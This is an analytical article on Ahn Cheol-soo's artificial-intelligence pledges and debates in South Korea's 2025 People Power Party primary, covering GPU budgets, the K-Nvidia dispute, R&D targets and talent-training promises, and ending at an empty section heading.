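# Ahn Cheol-soo's AI pledges in the 2025 People Power Party presidential primary

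## Ahn Cheol-soo and the Korean argument over AI before the primary, November 2024 to March 2025

Ahn Cheol-soo is a South Korean lawmaker who trained as a physician, wrote the country's first antivirus program, V3, and founded the security company AhnLab in 1995. In April 2025 he sought the presidential nomination of the People Power Party (PPP), the main conservative party, on a promise to make Korea one of the world's top three powers in artificial intelligence, behind only the United States and China. He was 63, in his fourth term in the National Assembly, and had run for president three times. In 2012 he stood as an independent and withdrew. In 2017 he came third. In 2022 he dropped out less than a week before the vote and endorsed the PPP's Yoon Suk Yeol, who then beat Lee Jae-myung of the liberal Democratic Party by 0.73 percentage points. Kim Arin (2025), in the Korea Herald interview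 *'Yoon won't last a year in office'*, noted that many credit Ahn with tipping that election. The narrow margin makes this plausible.

Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, the Assembly impeached him, and on 4 April 2025 all eight judges of the Constitutional Court voted to remove him, as International IDEA recorded in *Republic of Korea* (2025). The country had 60 days to elect a successor and voted on 3 June.

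The PPP settled its primary rules on 10 April and set a deadline of 3 May for choosing its candidate. Eleven people applied and the party admitted eight, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean presidential election* (2025). The first round, on 21 and 22 April, was decided entirely by opinion polls. Five firms each questioned 800 people, and the top four candidates advanced. The polls included only PPP supporters and independents, because supporters of other parties might have deliberately backed a weak opponent, as Kim Ji-hye explained in *PPP primary narrows to four* (2025). In the second round, on 27 and 28 April, polls made up half the score and party members' votes the other half. Members could vote if they had paid dues at least once in the past year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The 15 Dragons Stirring in People Power Party* (2025). That made 765,773 members eligible,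 according to the same paper's *People Power Party Finalizes 770,000 Electoral College Members*. A candidate with a majority would have won outright on 29 April. Otherwise the top two went to a runoff on 1 and 2 May, scored the same way.

These rules probably helped Ahn at first, because he had spent a decade courting unaffiliated voters, and hurt him later, because he had joined the PPP only in 2022. He reached the final four but did not advance.

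### The party's AI committee

The top-three goal predated Ahn's campaign and did not originate with him. Yoon had launched a presidential committee on AI with that aim in September 2024, as his office announced in *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). On 26 November, the PPP's floor leader, Choo Kyung-ho, set up a corresponding party committee, with Ahn as chair and lawmaker Choi Hyung-doo as deputy.

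Choo's AI programme focused mostly on computing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Choo Kyung-ho*. Public and private investors would put 4 trillion won into a national AI computing centre. Until it opened, the government would itself buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run large AI models and that come mostly from the American company Nvidia. Choo also wanted special loans for AI investors and tax credits close to those for chipmakers.

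Ahn had some standing on AI besides his company. In The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (2026), he recalled sponsoring the first comprehensive AI bill in the previous Assembly. According to the OECD, lawmakers eventually merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, which they passed on 26 December 2024. With so many bills combined, it is hard to say how much of the law is his.

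### Which chips, and how many

At its second meeting, on 10 January 2025, the committee discussed a supplementary budget, an extra spending bill that Korean governments often pass partway through a year. Members wanted it to fund neural processing units (NPUs), chips designed only for AI calculations, which several Korean start-ups make. Ahn agreed and asked for talks to start as soon as possible. He blamed the lack of money for NPUs on the Democratic Party, which had led cuts to the 2025 budget. He was more cautious about a proposal by Chung Dong-young, a Democratic lawmaker, to spend trillions of won on GPUs, saying the scale needed careful thought, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kukim AI Special Committee "Securing Future Food Sources*.

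A decent argument for putting NPUs first is that Nvidia has a near monopoly on GPUs, and a country that depends on one foreign supplier can lose access. Ha Jung-woo, who ran AI research at the Korean internet company Naver, told the Democratic Party in February that if governments come to treat the best GPUs as strategic assets, Korea may struggle to import them, so it needs its own chips in the long run. But Ha wanted both kinds, and asked for a total of about 50,000 GPUs and NPUs by the following year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Democrats Focus Intensely on 'AI Support Measures' at Supplementary Budget Meeting*.

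Korean NPUs' ability to train AI models was in doubt. Training a model requires chips to process enormous amounts of data, while inference, which means using the finished model, is a lighter job. When the state research-planning institute KISTEP reviewed a government project to build data centres on domestic chips, it found no plan to obtain chips for training and little evidence that the leading products of the start-ups Rebellions and FuriosaAI could do it. The review cut the project's budget from 940.5 billion won to 403.1 billion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy"...57% Budget Cut for Domestic AI Semiconductor Project*. Money for NPUs in January would have helped Korean chip firms find customers but done little for a Korean company trying to train a large model.

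Ten days after the meeting, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that it said it had built with only about 2,000 cut-down Nvidia chips. The presidential AI committee took this as a reason for Korea to get more chips, though it could also be read as a sign that a mid-sized country needs fewer than everyone had thought. The committee's plan of 20 February, 국가인공지능위원회's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025) (roughly, "a plan to strengthen national AI capability by expanding computing infrastructure"), compared DeepSeek's 2,000 chips with the 1,961 Nvidia H100s that a 2023 survey had found in all of Korea. The committee also pointed out that a global company had trained a model with 405 billion parameters in 54 days on some 16,000 H100s, while a Korean company with 512 of them had needed 120 days for a model less than a tenth the size.

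After DeepSeek, politicians began proposing competing sums for AI spending. On 2 February, Ahn called for a supplementary budget of 20 trillion won for AI and household livelihoods, without saying how much would go to each. Opposition lawmakers wanted at least 5 trillion won for AI alone. The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 5 Trillion Won Sought... "GPU Supplementary Budget Gains Momentum* reports both figures, along with Ha's estimate of what the money would buy. At about 50 million won each, 20,000 H100s would cost 1 trillion won, or as much as 2 trillion with the fast networks that let them work as one machine.

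On 18 February the PPP and the government agreed on a target of increasing advanced GPUs from 2,000 to 20,000 by the first half of 2026. The government would secure 10,000 within the year, and a new national supercomputer would add 8,000. The existing 2,000 were the H100s from the 2023 survey, and the science ministry later described them in *Minister Lee Emphasizes Urgent Need for Supplementary Budget* as privately held. The tenfold increase is less reliable than it sounds, because it adds new public machines to an old count of company property and leaves out whatever companies had bought since. The supercomputer's 8,000 were mainly for scientific research, leaving the other 10,000 for model developers to count on. The presidential committee had calculated the 10,000 figure by assuming that ten companies would each need 2,000 H100s for half a year, with five companies using them at a time.

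Choi Hyung-doo, Ahn's deputy on the party committee, put the cost of GPUs and infrastructure at about 2 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling Party and Government* (2025). Ahn's own side was therefore asking for trillions of won within six weeks of his warning about spending trillions on GPUs. By then the parties agreed almost entirely on buying GPUs but differed over the amount.

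On 1 May the Assembly approved 1.9 trillion won for AI, including 1.63 trillion to buy 10,000 GPUs. Trials of domestic NPUs got 87.1 billion, about double their previous funding, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Supplementary Budget of 1.9 Trillion Won Finalized*. Ahn got the early extra budget he had wanted in January, but its priorities were closer to Chung's.

### The 52-hour week

The February meeting also discussed working hours. Korean law caps the working week at 52 hours, and the PPP wanted a special act for the chip industry that would exempt research and development staff from the cap. The Democratic Party opposed the exemption. Kwon Seong-dong, by then the PPP's floor leader, called the exemption essential for AI and said the act would not deserve its name without it.

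Drawing on his own experience in development, Ahn called the 52-hour week good enough for production but said development follows completely different rules. He believed the Democrats resisted because they had never done such work. His experience is a fair reason to doubt that one rule suits both a factory line and a design team, but it does not show that longer weeks produce better chips or that staff could refuse them. Ahn's reported remarks included no figures on either point. Two weeks later, he again argued, this time against Lee, that he had done this work and his opponents had not.

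### K-Nvidia

On 2 March the Democratic Party's think tank released a video in which Lee, then the party's leader, discussed AI with several experts. He said that if a company like Nvidia arose in Korea, with 70 percent of it in private hands and 30 percent shared among all citizens, the country might no longer need to rely on taxes. The press named the idea "K-Nvidia". Conservatives called it socialism, and Han Dong-hoon, a former PPP leader and later one of Ahn's rivals in the primary, compared it to nationalisation by South American dictatorships.

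Ahn made a more detailed attack on Facebook on 5 March. He asked whether Lee thought Nvidia was a machine for stamping out fish-shaped pastries. Nvidia began by making chips for computer graphics and rose to the top because those chips turned out to suit AI. Nobody could have known this when it started, Ahn argued, so he asked how a state could hand citizens shares in a company whose direction and survival were still uncertain. He also objected that a third of Nvidia, a company then worth about 3 trillion dollars, would cost 1,450 trillion won, more than the whole National Pension Service fund. He said the state could not afford to buy such a stake and, in a market economy, could not seize one. He added that shares are a poor source of steady income because their prices swing. The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheol-soo on Lee Jae-myung's remarks* reports the argument at length, but its translation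 gives 1,450 trillion won as the value of all of Nvidia. *K-Nvidia* (2025), by the Korea Herald's Ahn Sung-mi, has the correct figure.

Lee answered his critics the same day at a party meeting. He said the Taiwanese government had put up 48 percent of the money for TSMC, now the world's leading contract chipmaker, and asked why Korea alone should refuse to invest in future industries. Private companies could not bear the cost alone, he said, because 100,000 GPUs would cost about 5 trillion won. That figure covers the chips, and Ha estimated that networking could double it. A sovereign wealth fund or a national fund could invest on everyone's behalf and share out the returns, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung, Criticizing the Ruling Party's 'K-NVIDIA' Remarks* (2025). The next day his party announced plans for a 50 trillion won fund to hold shares and bonds in high-technology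 firms.

The slogan stated Lee's idea poorly. In the original conversation, which The Asia Business Daily reported in *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges*, Lee started from distribution. He thought AI would raise productivity enormously, and that if a few companies owned the machines, they would keep the gains. Kim Arin's *AI plans emerge as central theme in South Korean politics* (2025) reports that he put this more plainly to the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari on 22 March, warning that a handful of firms could monopolise the wealth and deepen inequality. Both parties also wanted the state to spend heavily on AI. If the state spends through grants and tax credits, the public carries part of the risk while shareholders keep the profit, whereas taking shares gives the public some of the profit too. The PPP had already accepted a version of this in February, when it backed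 a plan for the state to put 200 billion won of capital into the company running the national computing centre.

Ahn's argument about price fails against that version, because Lee was imagining a company that did not yet exist, and an early stake is cheap. Taiwan's government, for example, put 100 million dollars into TSMC in 1987. Ahn's argument about uncertainty is stronger, because most start-ups fail and officials have no special ability to pick the ones that will succeed. The usual answer is a fund that invests in many firms. The Democratic Party's fund could work that way, but that would be very different from owning 30 percent of one Korean Nvidia.

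The 30 percent stake is the weakest part of the proposal. Growing companies issue new shares to raise money, which shrinks the stake of any owner who does not buy some of them. Lee Jun-seok, a lawmaker from a smaller conservative party, pointed out that the stake of Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had fallen from 20 percent to 3.5 percent. The Taiwanese government's stake in TSMC has fallen from 48 percent to 6.4 percent, partly because the government let its holding run down. Ahn Sung-mi calculated that this remaining stake pays about $940 million a year in dividends, while Korea collects about 250 times as much in tax. At the same rate, a 30 percent stake in TSMC would pay less than 2 percent of Korea's tax revenue. The shares would be worth more than a year of that revenue, but a government can sell them only once. Lee Jae-myung's case for a public stake still holds, since it could make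 Koreans richer, but it would not free them from taxes.

### The debate that did not happen

At the end of the 5 March meeting, Lee said people in the PPP had plenty of opinions and challenged them to a public debate, in any format they liked, on AI investment, the state's role in it and the modernisation of the army. He named no opponent. Ahn accepted within hours and left the time and place to Lee, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheol-soo Accepts Lee Jae-myung's AI Debate Proposal*.

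By 19 March Ahn had heard nothing, and then news came that Lee would be talking to Harari. Ahn wrote scathingly that Lee had backed out of a debate he had proposed himself and was going to sit like a student before a foreign scholar when he should have been arguing with experts at home. The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheol-soo* reports that he suspected Lee of wanting to cover the embarrassment of K-Nvidia. Lee had made his offer to Ahn's party and did not owe Ahn himself a debate. But Ahn chaired the party's AI committee, which made him the obvious person to send, and with "any format" on offer, a scheduling problem was unlikely. It is a pity that the two men conducted a real disagreement about what the state should own through Facebook posts and party meetings.

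Ahn returned to AI in his interview with Kim Arin on 27 March. He called it alarming that Chinese services such as DeepSeek might dominate the industry, since Korean data could end up with the Chinese government. Korea's National Intelligence Service had already issued a privacy warning about DeepSeek, and Ahn said the state had to protect private users as well as public institutions. The risk he described applies to DeepSeek's online service, whose users send their text to the company. DeepSeek also publishes its models, and an office can run a copy on its own computers without sending anything to China. His concern is therefore more a reason to control where the software runs than to avoid Chinese models altogether.

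In the same interview, he said he would enter the PPP primary if the court removed Yoon, and cited his experience in technology as a reason to choose him. The court ruled eight days later.

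## What Ahn promised in April 2025: money, people and computing

Ahn declared his candidacy on 8 April, four days after the ruling. He promised a five-year plan in which the state and companies would together invest hundreds of trillions of won in AI to catch up with the leading countries. The idea borrowed from the five-year economic plans that Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea from 1961 to 1979, used to industrialise the country. The plan included training one million AI specialists and also covered quantum computing, cyber security and medicine, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheol-soo Announces Fourth Presidential Run*.

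Park's government controlled the banks and could decide which firms got credit. A president in 2025 did not have that power, and Ahn instead appealed to companies and citizens, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jeong Dong-young*. The reports of his speech give no split between public and private money. The government's AI budget for 2025 was 3.6 trillion won, even after the supplementary budget had doubled it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI takes center stage as candidates unveil plans* (2025). "Hundreds of trillions" means at least 200 trillion won, or 40 trillion a year for five years. That is eleven times the 2025 budget, so companies would have had to supply nearly all of the money.

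Such a sum is not absurd in Korea. In June 2026 Lee Jae-myung, by then president, announced three industrial mega-projects costing 1,558 trillion won, with the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group beside him (Theresia, 2026, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*). Totals of that size presumably include the big firms' own planned spending, so a candidate who promises one is mostly predicting what other people will do with their money.

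On 13 April Ahn published ten pledges, which had more numbers and less about AI. AI was now one of five industries he would build up, alongside semiconductors, future mobility, biotechnology and Korean services. He promised to put Korea in the world's top three in AI by 2035, raise spending on research and development (R&D) to 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and train one million core workers in science and technology. A 20 trillion won fund would back start-ups, and schools would get AI-centred curricula, The Asia Business Daily reported.

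Ahn's 2035 date was cautious. Kim Moon-soo, a former labour minister and one of his rivals, said in their 19 April debate that the government's target was 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"You don't know much about AI, do you?" Ahn Cheolsoo asks*. A president elected in June 2025 would leave office in 2030, so voters could not have held Ahn to his date while he was in power. Still, ten years is probably the more honest estimate. He had given the same timeframe in November 2021, at the start of his previous campaign, when he said Korea would realistically need ten years to join the world's top five economies.

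Much of the 2025 platform came from that campaign. Park Junyi's *Ahn Cheol-soo Announces First Pledge* reports a promise to raise R&D to 5 percent of GDP, train 500,000 core specialists in five fields and create a 2 trillion won fund. In 2025 Ahn kept the 5 percent target, doubled the number of specialists and made the fund ten times as large. The five fields in 2021 were displays, batteries, small nuclear reactors, hydrogen and biotechnology. AI was not among them, and only biotechnology was also on the 2025 list. Ahn had cared about AI for years, but he seems to have added it to a plan he had designed for other industries.

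In an interview on 20 April, Ahn promised to build an "AI expressway", comparing it to the Gyeongbu Expressway that Park had built from Seoul to Busan. He said he would offer companies incentives to develop hardware, and would also develop software and content, including large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Asked how he differed from Lee, he called a government-led AI effort nonsense and said the private sector had to lead innovation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *PPP candidate Ahn Cheol-soo touts science background* (2025).

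The two halves of that answer are in tension, since the state built Park's expressway and Park's planners chose which industries would grow. Ahn had been more consistent in January 2020, when he said that government should stop pulling the cart from the front and push it from behind, as The Asia Business Daily reported. The two halves can be reconciled if the state builds only what every firm needs, such as data centres and training, and leaves the products to companies, but Ahn's list of five chosen industries goes further than that. The Lee government also used the expressway metaphor. Its plan of February 2026, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) (roughly, "Korea's AI action plan"), puts an "AI expressway" first among its twelve strategic fields.

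### Five percent of GDP

Reports differ on whether the target of 5 percent of GDP covered all R&D or only AI-related R&D. In the ten pledges, it covered all R&D in the country. Ahn repeated that version on 25 April at a public forum in Pangyo, the technology district in his constituency, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheolsoo and Lee Junseok Speak in Unison on "Korean AI Model"*. But in an interview that same day, a journalist said he would raise *AI-related* R&D to 5 percent of GDP, and Ahn did not correct this. He replied that it came to nearly 100 trillion won and listed four uses for the money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheolsoo*.

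Both versions can be worked out from official figures. The science ministry surveys all R&D in Korea every year, whoever pays for it. The 2023 results appear in The Asia Business Daily's *Last Year, South Korea's R&D Investment Reached 119 Trillion Won* (2024), and the 2024 results in the same paper's *South Korea Ranks Second Globally in R&D Expenditure-to-GDP Ratio* (2025). The third row below follows from the first two.

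| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total R&D, trillion won | 119.1 | 131.0 |
| Total R&D as a share of GDP | 4.96% | 5.13% |
| 5 percent of GDP, trillion won | 120.0 | 127.7 |
| Part paid by the state, trillion won | 28.1 | 27.8 |

If Ahn meant all R&D, his target required little extra spending. According to the latest figures available to him, which the ministry had published in December 2024, Korea was 0.04 percentage points short, or about 1 trillion won. Korea had already passed the target in 2024, but the ministry did not publish the survey showing this until December 2025. The increase came from private and foreign funding, which rose by more than 12 trillion won from 2023 to 2024, while state funding fell slightly.

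If Ahn meant AI alone, the promise was impossible, because Korea would have had to spend as much on AI research as it spent on all research. The sum is more than four times the government's total R&D spending and over thirty times its AI budget.

The first reading has better support, because Ahn's own list of pledges used it and the AI-only version began with an interviewer. The second fits the "hundreds of trillions" of his declaration, since a hundred trillion won a year for five years makes 500 trillion. But no report shows Ahn making that connection, and he may have used one number for two ideas. His conversion was off under either reading, because five percent of GDP was at least 120 trillion won, and "nearly 100 trillion" is about 4 percent.

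There is also reason to doubt that the ratio was a sensible target. Taesuk Oh, who heads the research-planning institute KISTEP, pointed out in *World's No. 2 in R&D Investment Ratio* that Korea's growth kept slowing while its R&D ratio ranked second in the world. Companies supply about 78 percent of the money, and ten of them account for more than half of that. Korea could therefore have met Ahn's target through higher spending by Samsung and SK Hynix in a good year, even if research at smaller firms stagnated, which Oh said was happening.

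The money would buy hardware and build AI data centres, develop software, pay for training facilities, and translate Korean texts from before the Joseon dynasty, which began in 1392, into modern Korean. These four uses match the shortages of hardware, software, talent and content that Ahn said he kept hearing about when he visited companies as chair of the party's AI committee. He gave no amount for any of the four uses. Some of this spending would not count towards the 5 percent, because the ministry's survey follows OECD rules, which include data centres built for researchers but exclude ordinary teaching and data centres that run commercial services.

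The old texts seem out of place among the pledges, and Ahn did not explain them properly until a July 2026 interview with The Asia Business Daily. Scholars had translated the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, the court's official records, and writers then drew on them for the film *The King and the Clown* and the television drama *Dae Jang Geum*. Ahn said AI trained on such material could create new value in the same way. He had made a related argument for a Korean AI model at Pangyo, saying that no single model can give answers that suit every country's culture.

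This idea is reasonable and cheap. Few Korean texts survive from before 1392, so translating them would cost a tiny part of 100 trillion won. It is less clear that the translations would do much for AI. The film and the drama came from people who read the Annals, and more translations would help such people even if no one trained a model on them.

### One million people

Ahn promised throughout April to train one million people, but he kept changing how he described them. On 8 April he called them AI specialists. On 13 April they were core workers in science and technology, a group that could include people outside AI, such as chemists or naval engineers. On 20 April he called them science talents, and at Pangyo on 25 April he called them science and technology professionals.

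In the interview on that last date, the journalist said a million was a lot for a country of 50 million and asked Ahn how he would do it. Ahn answered that steam, electricity and information technology had been tools that only a few experts needed to use, whereas AI was a colleague that works alongside people. He described a car worker in a powered exoskeleton who fits parts to within a tenth of a millimetre with little effort. When the journalist asked whether he meant many people able to use AI rather than a small number of specialists, Ahn said that was why he had chosen one million and not ten thousand, the target of his rival Han Dong-hoon.

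The history in this answer is doubtful. Nearly everyone uses electricity and computers, but very few people design power stations or operating systems. AI will probably follow the same pattern. That supports teaching everyone to use it, but is a poor reason to treat users and specialists as a single group.

Han attacked the number the next day, in a televised debate among the last four candidates. He asked where Ahn would find a million core specialists when only several hundred thousand babies are born each year, and whether they would be trained to the bachelor's or doctoral level. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Where Will One Million Core Science Talents Come From?*, Ahn replied that Korea could create new institutions like Ecole 42, a French programming school, and that he did not mean a million every year. The article includes no answer from him about the level.

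Han's point about births is weaker than it seems, because the roughly 238,000 children born in Korea in 2024 will be only eleven in 2035. The people who turn 20 between 2026 and 2035 were born between 2006 and 2015, when Korea had roughly 435,000 to 500,000 births a year. A million people would be a little over one in five of this group of about 4.6 million. That is a very high share, but adults can also retrain and foreigners can move to Korea. Ahn's ten pledges included an immigration policy to attract scientific workers, so it is odd that he cited a French school instead.

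Ahn's pledge ranges from impossible to already achieved, depending on the answer to Han's question about skill. If Ahn meant researchers, adding another million would take 87 years at the 2024 rate of growth. Korea had 603,566 researchers across all fields in 2023, up 2,036 from the year before, and added 11,497 in 2024. If he meant AI experts in the strict sense, Ahn said in 2020 that Korea trained about 450 a year, and training a million would take 22 years even at a hundred times that rate.

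If any science or engineering degree counts, Korea would produce a million graduates by 2035 with no new policy, since its universities award very roughly 100,000 bachelor's degrees a year in those subjects. If anyone who works with AI counts, Korea already has far more than a million. Jang Ji-yeon's *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책* (roughly, "the Lee Jae-myung government's policy for promoting AI") reports that 51.8 percent of Korean workers have used generative AI in their jobs, about twice the American share. In a workforce of some 28 million, that is well over ten million people.

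Ahn's target looks unrealistic even with schools modelled on Ecole 42. The school charges no fees and has no teachers, and its students learn by completing projects and marking each other's work, so it is cheaper to expand than a university. But 42 Seoul, the state-funded branch Korea has had since 2020, admits students in the hundreds. Even if each new school trained 1,000 people a year, Ahn would have needed a hundred schools running at once for ten years. The model also suits programmers better than chip designers or research scientists, who need laboratories and supervisors.

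In January 2020, Ahn visited the AI graduate school at KAIST, the science university in Daejeon where he used to teach, and said Korea needed 100,000 specialists for what he called the fourth industrial revolution. The number came from a plan by the Chinese internet company Baidu to train about 100,000 AI engineers in three years, which he compared with Korea's 450 a year. China has more than 25 times Korea's population, so the target was already ambitious, and five years later he asked for ten times as many.

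Other politicians made similar pledges. Lee Jae-myung had proposed training 100,000 AI professionals in February 2025, as The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung's Plan to Train 100,000 AI Professionals* reported, and Kim Moon-soo promised 200,000. Kim Kyung-soo, a Democratic contender, promised 1.11 million, more than Ahn, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Candidates Pledge Hundreds of Trillions in Investment*. Ahn's party did not keep his figure. In its platform for the June election, 국민의힘 (2025), the PPP under its Korean name, promised 200,000 young AI specialists, a fifth of Ahn's number, but specified that they would come partly from larger intakes at AI graduate schools and at universities that specialise in software.

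### Chips, power and sites

Ahn's platform was least detailed on computing, which is surprising because the committee he chaired had spent the winter arguing about how many GPUs to buy. The reported pledges include data centres and incentives for hardware, but don't specify the number of chips, the choice between GPUs and Korean NPUs, or a data centre's site, owner or source of electricity.

Some of Ahn's rivals gave details that he did not, though their plans also left much unspecified. Lee promised at least 50,000 GPUs and wanted renewable energy to power the data centres, while Kim Moon-soo preferred nuclear power, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Pledges' Presented as a National Solution*. Han's plan set aside 20 trillion won for a data highway and 40 trillion for energy, according to the same newspaper's *Han Donghoon Pledges 200 Trillion Won Investment Over 5 Years*. Ahn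 promised to develop next-generation nuclear plants as part of his climate policy, with no reported link to AI.

Electricity belonged in the plan because the computing hardware would need a lot of it. If a quarter of Ahn's 100 trillion won went on hardware, that 25 trillion won would buy about 250,000 H100s at the price, including networking, that Naver's Ha Jung-woo had estimated in February. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with the rest of the server and the cooling. Together they would need about 350 megawatts, a quarter of the output of one of Korea's newest nuclear reactors. Deciding where to put such a load or how to connect it to the grid can take longer than buying the chips.

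Ahn named places for research and industry but not for computing. On 13 April he assigned each region specialities, giving AI, green energy and farming to Honam in the south-west, and space, mobility and other advanced technology to Chungcheong in the centre. On 28 April, in Daejeon, Chungcheong's main city, he promised to make the region a centre of AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. He also pledged to greatly expand the special zone for AI research around KAIST and ETRI, the state electronics research institute. Cheonan and Asan would make chips and displays, and Cheongju and Sejong would become hubs for biotechnology and medical AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheolsoo Announces Four Major Pledges*.

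Daejeon is the sounder choice for research because the scientists are already there. But Ahn did not say what this meant for Honam, and the report of his visit mentions no budget. The visit took place on the last day of voting in the second round.

### Jobs and safety

Ahn's warnings about AI focused on unemployment. In a Facebook post on 14 April attacking Lee's AI plans, he called AI both an opportunity and a threat that would create some jobs, destroy others and force painful restructuring. He accused Lee of painting a rosy future and said Korea needed AI that works as a partner to people, not on its own, The Asia Business Daily reported. His example was the car worker in the exoskeleton. In the later interview, he said human jobs would disappear if carmakers built robot-only factories.

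He deserves some credit for raising this problem in a campaign in which most candidates spoke of AI as a source of growth. Jang estimates that generative AI could automate the jobs of 9.8 percent of employed Koreans, or close to three million people, and make another 15.9 percent more productive. But a carmaker will choose between a robot and a worker in an exoskeleton mainly on cost. Ahn hoped for the outcome in his partner model, but none of his reported pledges would change that cost, through taxes or subsidies for example, or support the people who lose out.

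Ahn's ten pledges also included a global AI cooperation body, listed with diplomatic goals such as joining the G7 by 2030 and a nuclear-sharing agreement. The report of the pledges does not explain what the body would do, who would join it or whether it would set rules.

Nothing else in the reported platform addresses AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. It had no pledge on testing powerful models before release, reporting accidents or AI-assisted cyberattacks, although cyber security was among the fields Ahn wanted Korea to lead. He could have built on recent Korean initiatives. The country hosted an international summit on AI safety in May 2024 and opened an AI Safety Institute that November in Pangyo, in his own constituency. The AI Basic Act, to which he had contributed a bill, requires developers of the largest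 models to assess and reduce their risks, so he may have thought the matter was settled for now. As reported, Lee's 14 April list of AI pledges had no safety item either.

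## How Ahn set his technical background against his rivals

Most of the leading candidates in spring 2025 promised enormous sums for AI, so Ahn could not stand out by doing the same. He argued instead that he understood AI and his rivals did not. The table lists the pledges of the four rivals he most needed to beat. Korea JoongAng Daily reported Lee's and Kim Moon-soo's pledges, and the Asia Business Daily reported most of Han Dong-hoon's. The Asia Business Daily's *Hong Joon-pyo "Invest 50 Trillion in AI, Supply 1 Million Houses"* covers the pledges of Hong, a former mayor of Daegu.

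| Candidate | Money | Other promises |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Jae-myung | 100 trillion won, public and private | At least 50,000 GPUs; a Korean ChatGPT, free for everyone |
| Han Dong-hoon | 200 trillion won over five years, half of it public | 10,000 AI specialists; seven data centres |
| Kim Moon-soo | A 100 trillion won fund for AI start-ups | 200,000 AI professionals |
| Hong Joon-pyo | At least 50 trillion won over five years, shared with quantum technology and superconductors | Wider exceptions to the 52-hour week |

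These totals are hard to compare. Lee said state money would draw in private investment, according to the Korean daily 메트로신문 (2025), but he did not say how much would come from each. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Highway" to Be Built Nationwide*, the science ministry planned after he won to spend about 16 trillion won over five years, with a goal of 100 trillion in combined public and private investment. Han promised 100 trillion from the state alone, which his campaign put at about 3 percent of the national budget each year. Hong's total also had to cover superconductors that work at room temperature and normal pressure, which nobody had made. A Korean team announced one in 2023, but other laboratories could not reproduce it.

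### Scientists and lawyers

According to The Asia Business Daily, Ahn said in a radio interview on 17 April that Korea no longer needed lawyers, who deal with the past, but managers and scientists, who deal with the future. He said he had been both a manager and a scientist.

Ahn made the case at more length in a 25 April statement, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheolsoo Criticizes "Legal Professional Candidates" as Obstacles*. He wrote that diplomacy, security and the economy had become inseparable for the first time in history, with science and technology at the centre of all three. He argued that only leaders who could debate with experts, like Angela Merkel of Germany or Xi Jinping of China, could win under these conditions, and that a lawyer who read out speeches written by aides would be an obstacle. He also said that because AI threatened people's jobs, a debate about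 AI was a debate about how they would make a living.

There is a good argument for having a president who understands the technology, because experts disagree and someone has to choose between them. When Ahn's committee discussed whether to buy GPUs or Korean NPUs, sensible people took both sides. A president who could not follow the reasoning would have had to trust whichever adviser sounded more confident.

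Ahn's own history gives the argument some support, because it shows that a president can surround himself with experts and still ignore them. In 2022 Ahn stepped aside for Yoon, a career prosecutor, hoping to contribute on science and education. He told Korea JoongAng Daily that he recommended an education minister early on and that the government rejected his choice. Yoon's government later cut the state research budget for 2024. But Ahn also said he did not regret the endorsement, which is hard to reconcile with his view that lawyers should not run the country.

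Ahn's examples of scientifically trained leaders are weaker. Merkel trained as a physicist, but she decided to close Germany's nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident, while Ahn wanted to develop new ones. Scientific training evidently does not settle questions like nuclear policy. Xi studied chemical engineering in the 1970s, but his doctorate is in law. Korea had already had a president with a technical background. Park Geun-hye, who took office in 2013, had a degree in electronic engineering, and the Constitutional Court removed her in 2017 over a corruption scandal.

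Ahn also told the newspaper that Taiwan has American security guarantees because of TSMC. The United States has no treaty obliging it to defend Taiwan, and the law under which it supplies Taiwan with weapons dates from 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded. The company probably does make Taiwan's safety matter more to Washington. But TSMC's origins are a poor argument for electing a scientist as president. Two of the officials who did most to build Taiwan's chip industry, the engineer Sun Yun-suan and the physicist K. T. Li, were ministers under a president with no scientific training.

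In the primary, Han's plan covered computing in much more detail than Ahn's, even though Han was a former prosecutor and Ahn had founded a software company. Han proposed two data centres for training models and five for running them, as well as support for Korean NPU makers and their customers. His infrastructure budget also included more than 70 trillion won for energy, according to the text of an Asia Business Daily article. (A subheading in the article gives 40 trillion, but the parts of the budget add up only with the larger figure.) Koh Dong-jin, who used to run Samsung Electronics' mobile business, presented the plan for Han on 30 April.

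Much of a president's work on AI is also legal. Ahn's disputes with Lee, for example, were about working hours, monopolies and who should own shares in a company. Lawyers have some practice at judging experts too, since courts regularly choose between rival expert witnesses.

Ahn could use his technical background to set himself apart from Yoon, Han and Hong, who had all been prosecutors, and from Lee, a lawyer with several trials under way. In the debate of 26 April, Ahn told Han that Koreans always choose a president unlike the last one and asked whether they would elect another prosecutor with little political experience. Han replied that Ahn had spent more than ten years in politics changing parties, according to the Asia Business Daily. The next day, the newspaper reported, Ahn described Kim, Han and Hong as former legal professionals and bureaucrats who looked to the past, and himself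 as the only scientist and entrepreneur who dealt with the future. Kim, however, had been a labour activist before he entered politics and had never practised law. Yang Hyang-ja, a former Samsung chip executive, had already gone out in the first round.

### Lee's plan and the delivery app

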